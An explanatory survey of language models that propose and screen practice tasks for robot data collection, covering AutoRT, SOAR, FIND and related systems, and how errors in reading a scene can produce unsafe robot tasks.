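# Language models that choose a robot's practice tasks: task proposal and self-generated curricula for robot data collection

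## Why robots are asked to choose their own practice tasks

Robots that handle objects learn from recorded attempts, and in most research a person decides what each attempt should be. In self-directed data collection, a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, makes that choice instead. The model receives a camera image of the robot's surroundings and proposes a task, such as putting a cube into a bowl. The robot tries it, a model judges the outcome, and the system saves the recording as training data before the next attempt. Two systems established this approach on real robots in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) announced AutoRT on 4 January, and *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (2024) introduced SOAR in July.

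A policy is the program or network that turns what a robot senses into actions. An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish, including its images and actions. The two main ways to train a policy are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce the movements in recorded demonstrations. Reinforcement learning lets the policy act, scores the result with a reward function (in the simplest case, 1 for success and 0 for failure) and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

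The policy in many recent systems is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Most VLAs are built from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the VLM provides knowledge of objects and words learned from the internet, and training it to imitate robot demonstrations adds the motor output, typically half a second to two seconds of movement at a time. The name VLA dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google model that wrote robot actions as if they were pieces of text.

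### Where the data run short

Language models could be trained on the large amount of text and images already on the internet, but records of robot movement have to be collected. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that Open X-Embodiment, a joint dataset from many robotics laboratories, has about 1/200,000 as many tokens (the small units into which models divide their data) as a large language-model corpus. Robot collections are growing, and *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) cites large studies with nearly 2,000 hours of data and popular vision-language-action models with tens of thousands. But 2,000 hours is roughly what one person works in a year, and each hour of data also requires a robot.

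People usually make such records by teleoperation, steering the robot remotely while the system logs its sensor readings and movements. This is slow even with a heavily optimised set-up. In *Duet*'s (2026) experiments with such a set-up, operators took an average of 228.4 seconds per task on four tasks for a pair of robots, while people doing the same tasks with their own hands were 5.4 times as fast. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports that Diffusion Policy, a widely used imitation-learning method, still needs on the order of a hundred demonstrations per task, and that even hundreds of demonstrations with one object will not carry over to other objects of the same type. At *Duet*'s pace, a hundred demonstrations of one task with one object would take more than six hours of steering.

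Adding operators increases data collection only in proportion, because output cannot exceed operator-hours times available robots. *RynnWorld-Teleop* (2026) tries to remove this limit by replacing the robot with generated video. Filming human hands is quicker, but a gripper differs from a hand, and converting hand motion into gripper motion often still requires a good deal of teleoperated data.

When robots act on their own, one person can collect data with several at once. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) had one person watch three to five mobile robots, and up to eight when the robots stayed in one place. They kept some teleoperation because they consider teleoperated data more diverse and more valuable for learning skills than data robots collect alone. A person supervising three robots would still steer one of them for up to a third of the episodes.

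At that point, the time people have to write instructions limits how much data the robots can collect. Each instruction has to fit the objects in front of a particular robot, and AutoRT's robots moved through offices, kitchens and cafeterias whose contents nobody had listed in advance. Their data contain more than 6,650 different instructions, which no one could sensibly have written before the robots set off.

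People also tend to write narrow task lists. *RoboGene* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 900 tasks written by human experts with 900 from its own task-writing system, using an inventory of 118 manipulation skills. The human tasks used about 18% of the skills, and simple ones such as pick and place made up more than 40% of the set. RoboGene's tasks used about 92%. The comparison somewhat favors RoboGene, because its sampler tracks how often each skill has appeared and offers the least-used ones to the model, which nearly guarantees wide coverage. The result for GPT-4o, a general language model without that sampler, may be more informative. It used only about 25% of the skills, so having a model write the tasks does not by itself widen the list much. People still steered the robots through the tasks RoboGene wrote.

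Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which more demonstrations of the same task brought diminishing returns, while training on a broader range of tasks and settings made policies easier to adapt.

### One turn of the loop

The full loop has eight steps: observe the scene, propose tasks, screen them, choose one, attempt it, judge the outcome, store the episode and retrain the policy. Real systems merge or skip some of these, but a small example shows what each does. Its objects come from the tabletop that *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used for its system, FIND. Suppose a robot arm faces a table with a cube lying on it, an empty bowl and a shut drawer. One camera views the table from outside, and another is mounted on the robot's wrist.

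The outside camera takes a picture, and a VLM identifies the facts that matter for the next decision, such as that the drawer is closed. The task proposer, the model that suggests what the robot should try next, then lists candidate tasks. "Put the cube into the bowl" and "open the drawer" are sensible. A language model might also propose "put the bowl in the drawer", which is impossible while the drawer is closed, or "wipe the table with the cloth" when there is no cloth.

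Task screening accepts or rejects each candidate task. A task is feasible if this robot could physically carry it out in the current scene, so screening rejects the cloth task, and also the bowl task while the drawer is shut. This step also covers safety. AutoRT's prompt included a robot constitution, a written list of rules that discouraged tasks with sharp objects, among others, so screening should reject a task that involves moving a knife left beside the bowl.

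AutoRT picks at random among the tasks that pass screening, while FIND favours tasks the robot has recently done badly. Suppose two tasks remain after screening, and the arm opened the drawer in 18 of its last 20 attempts but got the cube into the bowl in only 8 of 20. FIND would pick the cube task far more often. Researchers use the term "self-generated curriculum" for a sequence of tasks that the system picks in this way as the robot's skill and surroundings change.

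The VLA then receives the camera images and the instruction "put the cube into the bowl". The gripper picks up the cube and carries it to the bowl but opens slightly early, so the cube hits the rim and lands beside the bowl. A success judge, here another call to a VLM, compares images from before and after the attempt and returns 0. FIND uses this result as a reward to train the policy and records it to guide the choice of the next task.

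The system stores the images, actions, instruction and verdict as an episode. Whether a failed episode is useful depends on the training method. Imitation learning from successful attempts would not use it, whereas reinforcement learning can use its score of 0. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) want failures in the data for *PlayWorld* because they train a video model to predict what objects do when a robot touches them, and a model that has seen only successes predicts dropped cubes badly.

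*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes storing an episode from learning from it, which happens only when training changes the policy's parameters. A robot that sees a cube slip and reaches again is reacting with the same policy as before. Some teams collect data for months and then train. FIND trains during collection, and the robot pauses if collection gets too far ahead of training. The VLA stays fixed while a small second network learns corrections to its movements.

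The next turn starts from the scene the last one left. The cube is beside the bowl and within reach, so the robot can attempt the same two tasks again. If the cube had landed in the bowl, the robot could have practised "take the cube out of the bowl". FIND's eight tasks come in reversible pairs like this, so it largely avoids resets, which return the scene to a state from which practice can continue. A person would still have to step in if the cube fell on the floor. People were also needed at the start, when Fang and colleagues recorded 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each task before the robot practised alone.

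### Invented or listed tasks, simulated or real practice

The proposer in the example could have worked in two different ways. In PlayWorld, a VLM looks at the scene and invents an instruction, deliberately varying the verb and the object description. FIND's VLM only selects from eight tasks that people wrote. It recognises the scene, and relations that people also wrote specify which tasks are possible there. Fang and colleagues give two reasons for this restriction. It keeps every instruction within what the VLA can attempt, and it makes the possible moves from one scene to the next explicit. However, the robot can never practise a task that nobody thought of. PlayWorld has no such limit, but its VLM may invent an instruction that the robot cannot carry out. This matters less in PlayWorld because failed attempts are useful data.

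RoboGene's model composes new tasks, but only from fixed lists of scenes, objects and skills, and a person verifies each one.

Some robots work without a task proposer when they collect data to improve their models. Scanford, the robot in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025), scans library shelves, labels its pictures using the library's catalogue, and uses them to improve the model that reads the book spines. People chose this task, and it stays the same.

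Robots can also practice in a simulator, where a program resets the scene without human effort, reads the cube's position directly from memory, and no real objects can break. Attempts on hardware use up time, equipment, energy and often human effort, according to a survey by Gao and colleagues, and a failure may damage an object or leave the robot stuck. However, a policy trained in simulation may work poorly on a real robot, because simulated contact and images differ from real ones and the policy can come to depend on those differences. PlayWorld combines real and simulated practice by using real attempts to train a video model, which then serves as a simulator for further practice.

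### From self-play to robots in offices

Programs that set their own tasks are older than language models. In *SPADE*, a system in which a language model writes the training environments, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to PowerPlay, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2013 proposal for a program that keeps inventing tasks at the edge of its ability. Asymmetric self-play followed in 2017. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes how it trains two agents, Alice and Bob, by reinforcement learning. Alice acts for a while from some starting state, and the state she reaches becomes Bob's goal. The environment then returns to the starting state, and Bob tries to reach that goal. Bob earns a reward for reaching it and Alice earns one when he fails, so the goals get harder as Bob improves. A penalty can steer Alice away from goals that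 are too complex. When Bob fails, Alice's route serves as a demonstration.

The method worked for robot manipulation in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), where Alice learned to lift several blocks at once and to build a tower and steady it with a joint of the arm. Every such goal is feasible because Alice has just reached it. A language model proposes tasks in words without first carrying them out, so the later systems need a step to screen out infeasible ones. In return, the language model can propose tasks that people would recognise, such as wiping a counter, while Alice's towers have little household use.

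Language models began choosing practice tasks in 2023, at first in a video game and in simulation, not on real robots. Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft, combines an automatic curriculum, a library of reusable skills and repeated prompting with feedback from the game, according to Su (2026) in *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects*. Ahn and colleagues name Voyager as the work most similar to AutoRT. The same year, GenSim used language models to generate tasks for robot simulators. Its successor, GenSim2 (2024), follows the usual pattern, as described in *V-CAGE* (2026). A language model proposes a task and writes its code, planning and reinforcement-learning programs solve the task to produce demonstrations, and a policy trains on those demonstrations. GenSim2 covered up to hundreds of tasks with jointed objects. Progress since then has been uneven. *AnyTask* (2025) observed that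 people still designed most simulated tasks by hand, while *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) reports a collection of 16,450 saved task instances.

AutoRT applied the idea in occupied buildings, where 53 robots recorded 77,000 episodes over seven months. As far as Ahn and colleagues knew, it was the first system in which robots controlled by a language model drove around real settings and proposed their own goals. Its autonomous VLA, RT-2, rarely succeeded in these buildings, so the team ran it less often. Later that year, SOAR trained a policy on the episodes it had collected autonomously.

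By October 2025 the practice was common enough for *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) to list self-exploration as a separate category of robot data collection. The systems of 2026 need less human help. RADAR (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two to five human demonstrations, uses a VLM to generate tasks that suit the scene, and automates the reset. PlayWorld runs for up to eight hours without supervision, including overnight. FIND, the latest of these systems, learns while it practises, but it chooses its tasks from a list of eight, whereas AutoRT generated thousands of instructions in 2024. Fang and colleagues leave the open-ended discovery of new tasks to future work.

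## How a model turns a camera image into candidate tasks

AutoRT sent the robot to a location before proposing tasks, and the location limited which tasks it could propose. Ahn and colleagues made one map per environment and copied it to every robot working there. For each object the robot had detected, the map holds a position and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the object, with similar things getting similar lists. A search for "sponge" therefore leads to a place where something looked like a sponge, even if nobody labelled it.

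The team wanted the robots to visit some of these places more often than others. They averaged the embeddings of several dozen object names from earlier projects, such as apple, soda can, cup and sponge, and scored each place by how closely its object matched that average. They rescaled the scores so that the best match got 1 and the worst got 0, then drew destinations with probability proportional to score^β. The worst match was therefore never drawn, and a larger β would favour good matches more strongly. With β = 1, the value they used, a place scoring 0.9 is drawn three times as often as one scoring 0.3, and with β = 2 it would be drawn nine times as often.

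Ahn and colleagues did this to steer the robots towards easier tasks. The rough list includes "human", although AutoRT's rules forbid tasks involving people, and the team neither revised the list nor tested its effect.

People also influenced the tasks by choosing which objects to place around the robot. AutoRT generates tasks only from what the robot sees, so in an office it mostly proposes office tasks. To widen the range of tasks, the team gathered more than 100 assorted objects, such as plastic toys and soda cans, and scattered some of them around the buildings, swapping them daily.

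### The prompt behind AutoRT's proposals

When the robot reaches a scene, a VLM describes the camera image in text and names five objects, such as soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge. A separate language model then writes tasks from this text without seeing the image, so the tasks will probably leave out any object the VLM overlooks and may well include objects it imagines. Ahn and colleagues count this reliance on the VLM's text among AutoRT's main weaknesses. Even when the description is correct, its wording affects the tasks. The team tried two VLMs, and FlexCap, which mentions colours more, led to tasks such as "close the blue and white box", while PaLI led to plainer ones such as "pick up the chip bag".

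The prompt first gives the language model the role of a robot working in an office. It then lists the rules of the robot constitution, an optional human command such as "collect gardening tasks" ("N/A" by default), the scene description and the objects. The prompt ends with instructions that depend on who or what will carry out the task, because AutoRT samples the policy for an episode before it generates any tasks. Ahn and colleagues did not train the language model for this job, so its information about the robot comes entirely from the prompt.

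AutoRT could use three policies: a person steering the robot, the RT-2 model, and a short script that lowers the gripper onto a detected object, closes the gripper and lifts. The prompt ended differently for each policy.

| Policy | Tasks the prompt asks for | Tasks per request | Episodes collected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Complex, dexterous and useful tasks, no plain pick and place | 10 | 3,060 | 82% |
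| RT-2 | Seven templates, such as "move x near y" and "open x" | 10 | 936 | 4.7% |
| Scripted pick | "Pick" followed by an object | 3 | 73,293 | 21% |

For the scripted program the prompt leaves out the scene description, since a list of objects is enough.

AutoRT then makes another language model call to check the proposals. The model assigns each task to one of the three policies or rejects it with a reason, and AutoRT picks at random among the tasks that fit the policy it drew. In one example, AutoRT had drawn teleoperation and had five proposed tasks. The model assigned two to the teleoperator and two to RT-2, and rejected the fifth because it needed two arms, so AutoRT picked from the two teleoperation tasks.

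This pipeline ran in four office buildings, at its peak used more than 20 robots at once, and produced the roughly 77,000 episodes and 6,650 different instructions mentioned earlier. Starting in a new place took less than a day because the team only had to change the boundary within which the robots could drive.

About 95% of the episodes in the table came from the scripted program, whose prompt allows one verb, so the language model only chose a noun from a list that the VLM had given it. The open-ended task invention that AutoRT became known for happened mostly in the 3,060 episodes that people steered. Many of the thousands of different instructions may therefore differ only in the object.

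### How good the proposals were

Ahn and colleagues also tested the proposed tasks before the checking step had removed any. They put the robot in front of five scenes and collected 75 tasks from each of three methods. The first method joined a random verb from a fixed list to an object the VLM had identified, much like the instructions written for RT-1, an earlier Google model. The second was AutoRT without a human command, and the third was AutoRT with one, such as "collect gardening tasks" or "how would you clean this mess?". The team scored each task for feasibility and for relevance, meaning whether it followed the command.

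Of 75 tasks from each method, 39 (52%) were feasible with the templates, 62 (83%) with AutoRT without a command, and 58 (77%) with AutoRT given one. The templates failed because the verb and noun were chosen separately, which produced tasks such as "open keyboard" and "open glass". A language model rarely produces such phrases because people rarely write them.

The gap between 83% and 77% is four tasks from only five scenes, too little to show that commands make proposals less feasible. The sample outputs suggest why they might. Without a command, AutoRT proposed picking up a glass and putting it back down, or moving a potted plant to the other side of the table. With the gardening command, it proposed pouring water from a bottle into the planter and removing dead leaves. The tasks proposed with a command are harder, so more of them can go wrong, and the 83% without a command is partly due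 to very easy tasks.

The command made the proposed tasks clearly more relevant to the theme. Without it, 28% of AutoRT's tasks fitted the theme, compared with 27% of the template tasks. These probably fitted by accident, because a table with plants on it will produce some gardening tasks whatever the method. With the command, the share rose to 61%, so one sentence from a person can partly redirect a robot's practice.

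The test has two limits for data collection. First, it counts a task as feasible if the robot could do it in principle, even if its policy can't. RT-2 succeeded in fewer than one in twenty of its episodes. Second, the sample tasks are full sentences with varied verbs, which look like answers to the open teleoperation prompt. If so, the percentages describe the small, inventive part of AutoRT's output better than the "pick" tasks that made up most of it.

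### Choosing from a list with yes-or-no questions

*Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (SOAR) notes that, in theory, one could show a capable VLM the scene and ask it for a task. The SOAR team decided against this because CogVLM, the openly available VLM they used, could not judge what the robot was able to do in a given scene. It might, for example, suggest opening a microwave whose door the arm could not reach. The team instead chose the objects for each of ten tabletop scenes and wrote the 36 tasks themselves, with two to six per scene.

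This left the VLM to judge only which of the listed tasks were feasible at the moment. GPT-4 first rewrote each task as a yes-or-no question about the picture and noted which answer would mean that the task was feasible. CogVLM then received the question with a photograph of the table. Because it tended to answer in a sentence, GPT-4 reduced the answer to true or false. The task counted as feasible if this matched the answer noted earlier.

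For the task "put the green block into the brown bowl", GPT-4 generates the question "Is the green block in the brown bowl?" and specifies that the task is feasible if the answer is false. Given the photograph, CogVLM answers that the block is outside the bowl, on the edge of the platform. GPT-4 converts this answer to false, so the task is feasible and SOAR may attempt it.

The method suits CogVLM, which did well on benchmarks that ask questions about pictures. Asking where a block is is much closer to those benchmarks than asking what an arm can do. But the method also changes the meaning of "feasible", because the question checks only whether a task is already done, and SOAR treats every listed task that is not yet done as one the robot can try. If the green block had rolled to a corner that the arm cannot reach, or if someone had taken it away, CogVLM would still have answered no, and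 the task would still have counted as feasible.

This worked in SOAR because people had prepared the tasks and workspace in advance. They listed only tasks the arm could physically do and put plexiglass barriers around the tables to keep objects from falling off. They also paired every task with its opposite, such as putting the block in and taking it out, opening and closing the drawer, or folding and unfolding the cloth. The put-in and take-out tasks can share one question because they require opposite answers. Whichever answer CogVLM gives about the green block, one of the two tasks is available, so the arm always has a next task.

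Fixed task lists are still in use even with better VLMs. FIND, from September 2026, could use models that did not exist when SOAR ran. Fang and colleagues tried five, and the best selected feasible tasks correctly in 96 of 100 test scenes. They still kept the fixed list of eight tasks and the hand-written rules about when each is possible.

Fang and colleagues' reasons for using a list of tasks have less to do with the model's vision than SOAR's did. They assume that practice refines abilities the VLA already has and does not create new ones, so an invented task outside its range would use up robot time on failures from which FIND could learn little. They acknowledge that practice is limited by how well the list covers the situations that arise on the table.

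### Varying the wording of an instruction

PlayWorld's VLM works directly from the camera images, without a list, and writes instructions such as "push the object forward" or "stack the object" for a VLA to carry out. PlayWorld therefore skips AutoRT's step of passing a text description of the scene from one model to another.

Yin and colleagues have the VLM vary its verbs and object descriptions to make use of what most teams would treat as a defect in their VLA. The VLA manages ordinary commands such as "pick up the object", but an unfamiliar verb can make it move quite differently. Rewording commands therefore gives them the varied contact they want between gripper and objects, without adding random noise to the movements or designing a reward for novelty. Yin and colleagues argue that the resulting motion also resembles what a policy does in real use, since the robot is always trying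 to do something.

The VLM also creates a task when an object drifts towards the edge of the robot's reach. It instructs the VLA to bring the object back, so part of the tidying becomes practice. Because no task refers to a fixed set of objects, the team could add or remove objects during collection.

PlayWorld's proposer chooses tasks based only on the current scene. Yin and colleagues describe no mechanism to stop it from proposing nearly the same push repeatedly, and they acknowledge that the method produces redundant recordings. They address this during training by showing the video model common motions first and rarer ones later. Other teams address it earlier by giving the proposer a record of what the robot has already done.

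### Proposers with a memory

*Imagine, Verify, Execute* (Lee, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) describes IVE, a system that keeps a record of scenes. IVE uses a VLM (GPT-4o in the main experiments) to convert the camera image into a scene graph, which lists the objects and the relations between them. For a table with a red cup, a blue block and a tray, the graph might record that the block is stacked on the tray and the cup is near the tray.

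A second component, the explorer, receives the image, the graph and similar graphs from memory. It generates a new graph with the same objects in different relations, for example with the cup on the tray and the block beside it, and then writes a sequence of skills that should lead there. A task in IVE is therefore an arrangement of objects that has not yet occurred on the table.

The memory stores every graph so far. IVE counts the edits needed to turn one graph into another and retrieves the stored graphs within a set number of edits of the current scene, so the explorer can avoid arrangements it has already produced. The verifier, another VLM component, uses the same memory. It predicts what the proposed skills would do and compares the prediction with the imagined graph. It also checks whether the arm can reach and whether the result would be stable. If the tray is already full, for example,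 the verifier rejects the plan, explains why, and suggests moving the block off first. The explorer then tries again.

Lee and colleagues measured what these parts contribute by removing them one at a time and counting the different arrangements the robot reached. The count fell by 22% without the memory and by 27% when simple rules replaced the explorer in proposing new scenes. Choosing tools at random, without planning, produced fewer than half as many arrangements as the full system. The memory also seems to explain why IVE outperformed people in longer simulation runs. People did about as well as IVE over the first 50 moves and then fell behind, which Lee and colleagues think happened because they forgot which arrangements they had already made. On a real arm, IVE did slightly worse than an expert.

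These counts favour IVE somewhat, because they measure arrangements in the same terms IVE uses to plan. Wiping the table or pouring water would barely change the counts, since such tasks change few relations between objects. IVE could not have done these tasks anyway, because its human-written skills only place an object relative to another, place it in a region of the table, or clear obstructing objects away.

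In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), language models control a robot by writing short programs that call ready-made functions for seeing and moving. When a program succeeds, RATS extracts the useful parts as new functions, adds a description of each, and stores them in a skill library. When a program fails, RATS stores a short lesson, such as a condition that should have held before the attempt, in a failure memory.

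In RATS, the task proposer receives the scene, the skill library, the failure memory and a prompt that encourages it to explore. It writes a pool of candidate tasks, and a formula selects one that is fairly new and moderately difficult. The library describes what the robot can do. AutoRT's language model had only a fixed sentence in its prompt for this, whereas the library changes with practice. A new function starts as experimental, becomes verified if it keeps working, and disappears from later planning if it keeps failing. Every five rounds RATS also merges near-duplicate functions, and if recent failures point to the same missing ability, another component drafts a function to supply it.

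RATS has played only in simulation so far, which makes it easier to propose tasks. In LIBERO-PRO, one of its two play environments, RATS chooses a task first, and a component then builds a suitable scene. Doing this on a real table would require someone to fetch the objects. AutoRT and PlayWorld have to find a task that suits the scene already in front of the camera.

### What invention gains and what it costs

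All of these proposers work within limits that people set. SOAR and FIND fix whole tasks. AutoRT fixed the verbs for its autonomous policies, IVE fixes the skills, and RATS starts from a fixed set of basic functions and builds on them. PlayWorld's VLM can propose anything, but the VLA determines what the robot does. Designers must choose how large a piece to fix in advance, and each choice has drawbacks.

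The main advantage of fixing less in advance is that nobody needs to know what the robot will find. AutoRT could start in a new building within a day because its language model wrote tasks for whatever the VLM identified there. SOAR's approach needs a person to write a new task list whenever the objects change, which is little work for ten tables but a lot for four office buildings. A model that writes its own tasks can also follow a request like "collect gardening tasks" immediately, while a fixed list allows this only if it includes such tasks.

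The tradeoff is that the system has to reject tasks that nobody would have put on a list. In the test of 75, between a sixth and a quarter of AutoRT's proposals were infeasible before the check, and the system also had to reject any hazardous ones. An infeasible task that passes the check does little harm only where failures are useful data, as in PlayWorld.

Lists also let people arrange tasks so that each leaves the table ready for another, as in the task pairs in SOAR and FIND. A task the model invents may leave objects anywhere. PlayWorld has to have its robot retrieve stray objects partly for this reason, and IVE has a tool for clearing the workspace.

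A less obvious drawback is that invented tasks rarely repeat, which makes the robot's ability at each one hard to estimate. FIND uses the robot's last 20 attempts at a task, which works because there are only eight tasks. AutoRT averages fewer than twelve episodes per instruction, and many instructions probably came up only once or twice. A success rate means little for a task the robot has tried once. RATS avoids the problem by keeping records for each skill, so a new task already has a history if it draws on old skills. The lack of repetition also makes training harder. Ahn and colleagues note that AutoRT's data, with few examples of each task and great variety in scenes, are harder to learn from than the datasets that earlier robot models used.

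## Errors in reading the scene and the unsafe tasks they cause

All these proposers rely on a model to interpret a camera image, and the model sometimes misreads it. The harm depends on how the error changes the proposed task. Inventing an object usually leads to a task the robot cannot carry out, which wastes an attempt, but a model that overlooks a person can propose an ordinary-sounding task that injures someone.

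### What each error does to a proposal

When the scene description includes an object that isn't there, it leads to tasks such as "pick up the sponge" when there is no sponge on the counter. AutoRT's scripted picking program handles most of these cases safely because it searches for the named object first and ends the episode if it finds nothing. The task can become dangerous if the detector matches the name to something else. If it mistakes a yellow box cutter for the sponge, the arm closes on a blade, and the rule against sharp objects does not help because the task never mentions one.

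When a model overlooks an object or person, it can propose a task that would be safe if the scene contained only what it described. The robots in SOAR and FIND practise closing a drawer, and AutoRT's filter prompt gives "close drawer" as an example of an acceptable task. The same instruction is dangerous when someone's fingers are in the drawer. Such omissions are likely in AutoRT because its VLM names five objects per scene, however many there are.

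A person's hand can also enter the scene after the camera has taken its picture. According to the pseudocode that Ahn and colleagues published, the picking script locates its object once and does not look again, so the gripper could come down on the hand of someone reaching for the same object. The robots pause when the force on their joints passes a threshold, so they react to a person only after contact.

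The model may also identify an object correctly but misjudge its weight, material or contents. AutoRT's constitution forbids lifting anything heavier than a book, but a photograph of a closed cardboard box does not show whether it is empty or full of printer paper. "Pick up the cup" is safe when the cup is empty but unsafe when it holds hot coffee, because the script lifts the object 25 centimetres while adding small random rotations.

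Mistakes about where things are often come from the camera's angle. From a low viewpoint, a cube behind another can look as if it sits on top, so a robot given FIND's task "take the top cube off the other cube" has nothing to remove. If the model mistakes a pan on a lit burner for one on the counter, the task "put the cloth next to the pan" could start a fire.

The microwave task that SOAR's developers worried about came from misjudging the robot's reach, since the door was too far away for the arm. A task like this can be unsafe because the arm still moves. When AutoRT's picking script can get no closer to its target, it closes the gripper where it is and lifts. If the task is to pick up a can at the back of a shelf, the arm could instead lift the wine glass in front of the can.

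### What a written description leaves out

AutoRT turns the image into text before its language model writes any tasks. The description "a cup, a laptop and a napkin on a desk" fits both a desk with the cup safely in the middle and one with the cup on the edge, above a power strip. The language model receives the same words in both cases, so it is equally likely to propose "move the cup". A better language model would not help, because the description leaves out the cup's position and the power strip.

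The same limit applies to any later check that uses only the text. Such a check bases its verdict on the image's description and the proposed task, so if two images have the same description, the task must get the same verdict in both. If the task is safe in one scene and dangerous in the other, the check will either accept the dangerous task or reject the safe one.

AutoRT's filter receives even less information. Its prompt contains the constitution, the available policies and the proposed tasks, but neither the image nor the scene description. It can therefore catch a problem only if the wording of the task reveals it. One worked example in the prompt rejects "pick up a shadow" because a shadow is not a real object. If the VLM had mistaken the shadow for a black cloth, the filter would have received "pick up the black cloth" and had no reason to reject it.

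Ahn and colleagues acknowledge this bottleneck and add that motion blur and unfamiliar surroundings can also cause failures that spread through the system. They cite earlier work in which foundation models reasoned poorly about the physics of objects and the abilities of a particular robot. Ahn and colleagues ignored this problem for simplicity.

In AutoRT, people who could see the room made up for some of what the text left out. They removed unsafe objects beforehand, and at least one person kept the robots in sight unless barriers closed off the workspace. Teleoperators also rejected unsuitable tasks that the filter had let through.

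Scene graphs lose information in a similar way. IVE's example graph records that a red cup is near a tray but not whether the cup is full. In *HomeSafeBench*, a test of hazard-spotting in simulated homes, Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025) object that an earlier dataset, SafetyDetect, represents rooms mainly as objects and relations and so omits the visual evidence needed to recognise a hazard. IVE reduces the problem by giving its explorer the image as well as the graph.

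### Choosing feasible tasks in a hundred scenes

FIND sends the camera image straight to a VLM. Fang and colleagues compared the five models mentioned earlier by checking each one's selections for 100 workspace images against human labels.

| Model | Correct selections (of 100) | Mean response time (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96 | 4.1 ± 1.2 s |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96 | 7.3 ± 1.5 s |
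| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94 | 9.2 ± 3.1 s |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 33.5 ± 22.1 s |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88 | 4.4 ± 1.7 s |

The top four models differ by at most three scenes, which is too few to rank them, so speed is a better basis for choosing one. In one six-hour run, the robot completed 456 episodes, averaging about 47 seconds each. A four-second answer takes less than a tenth of that time, while Kimi K3 would add about half a minute to every episode if the robot waited for it. Fang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra, which would have made about 18 wrong selections if its 4% error rate held during the run.

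Those errors do little harm on this table, which holds two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. The model has to recognise only a few relations, such as whether the drawer is open. No task on the list depends on noticing a hazard, and the test does not cover people, hot liquids or unfamiliar objects. The score also combines two kinds of mistake. Leaving out a feasible task makes the robot's practice somewhat less varied, whereas including an infeasible one makes the arm attempt something it cannot do. In a busy kitchen, the rate of the second mistake would matter more than the combined score.

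### When the model finds nothing to do

SOAR needed a rule for scenes in which its VLM, CogVLM, judged none of the listed tasks feasible. When tasks come in pairs, such as putting a block in a bowl and taking it out, one of the two should almost always be feasible. But SOAR checks each task separately, so CogVLM could answer that the block was in the bowl when checking the first task and outside it when checking the second. A scene with no feasible task therefore probably meant that CogVLM had given contradictory answers.

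SOAR then commanded a random task from the list. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* reports that this happened occasionally but gives no count. It also reports that the attempt usually disturbed the objects enough for the VLM to read the next scene correctly.

The rule suits SOAR's enclosed tables and hand-picked tasks, where at worst the gripper would close on nothing or push a block aside. In a kitchen it would be dangerous, because whatever confuses the model often makes movement risky too. A person's arm may cover the bowl, or a glass may have tipped over. A random task such as "put the mug in the bowl" would then send the gripper into the area the model could not interpret, where it could hit the person's hand or break the glass instead of usefully disturbing the scene.

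AutoRT's picking script is more cautious and stops when it cannot find its object. A robot near people could also take another picture, wait or call its supervisor. These options take time, and if the scene is unreadable, the robot may sit idle until someone comes. SOAR's rule avoids this delay.

SOAR's arm follows goal pictures that an image-editing model generates from the current view. These pictures sometimes contained errors, but SOAR generated a new one from the latest view every 20 steps, or four seconds at its control rate, so a bad picture usually misdirected the arm only briefly.

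### Hazards that nobody points out

FIND's models had a short list of things to look for, but the models Yao and colleagues tested did not. In their simulated homes, a VLM controls a virtual inspector that can walk, turn, look up or down, and report hazards, with at most 20 actions per inspection. The hazards are fire, electric shock, falling objects (such as a coffee pot on the edge of a refrigerator), things to trip over, and dangerous items within a child's reach.

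The test has 1,000 inspections with one to five hazards each, for a total of 3,000 hazards. A report counts only if it names the right type of hazard and the right objects. Yao and colleagues measure precision (the share of reported hazards that are real), recall (the share of real hazards that the model reports) and F1, which is high only when both are high. The table gives results from the 2026 version of the test, in percent.

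| Inspector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (50 inspections) | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4 | 29.9 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 30.8 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 58.9 | 17.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 45.7 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.8 | 14.0 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model | 47.2 | 11.6 | 18.7 |
| The same small model after training | 58.3 | 37.1 | 45.3 |

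Yao and colleagues conclude that the models tend to overlook hazards, because most have much higher precision than recall. GPT-5.5 is an exception. It missed about 70% of hazards, and about 70% of its reports were wrong. Using it to screen tasks would let dangerous ones through and reject many safe ones.

The models did best on tripping hazards, of which GPT-5.5 found 57%. None of the five large models found more than 15% of the falling-object hazards or 18% of the items within a child's reach, and GLM-5V-Turbo found 0.3% of the items within a child's reach. These two kinds of hazard depend on what could happen next, while a tripping hazard such as a banana on the floor is visibly out of place.

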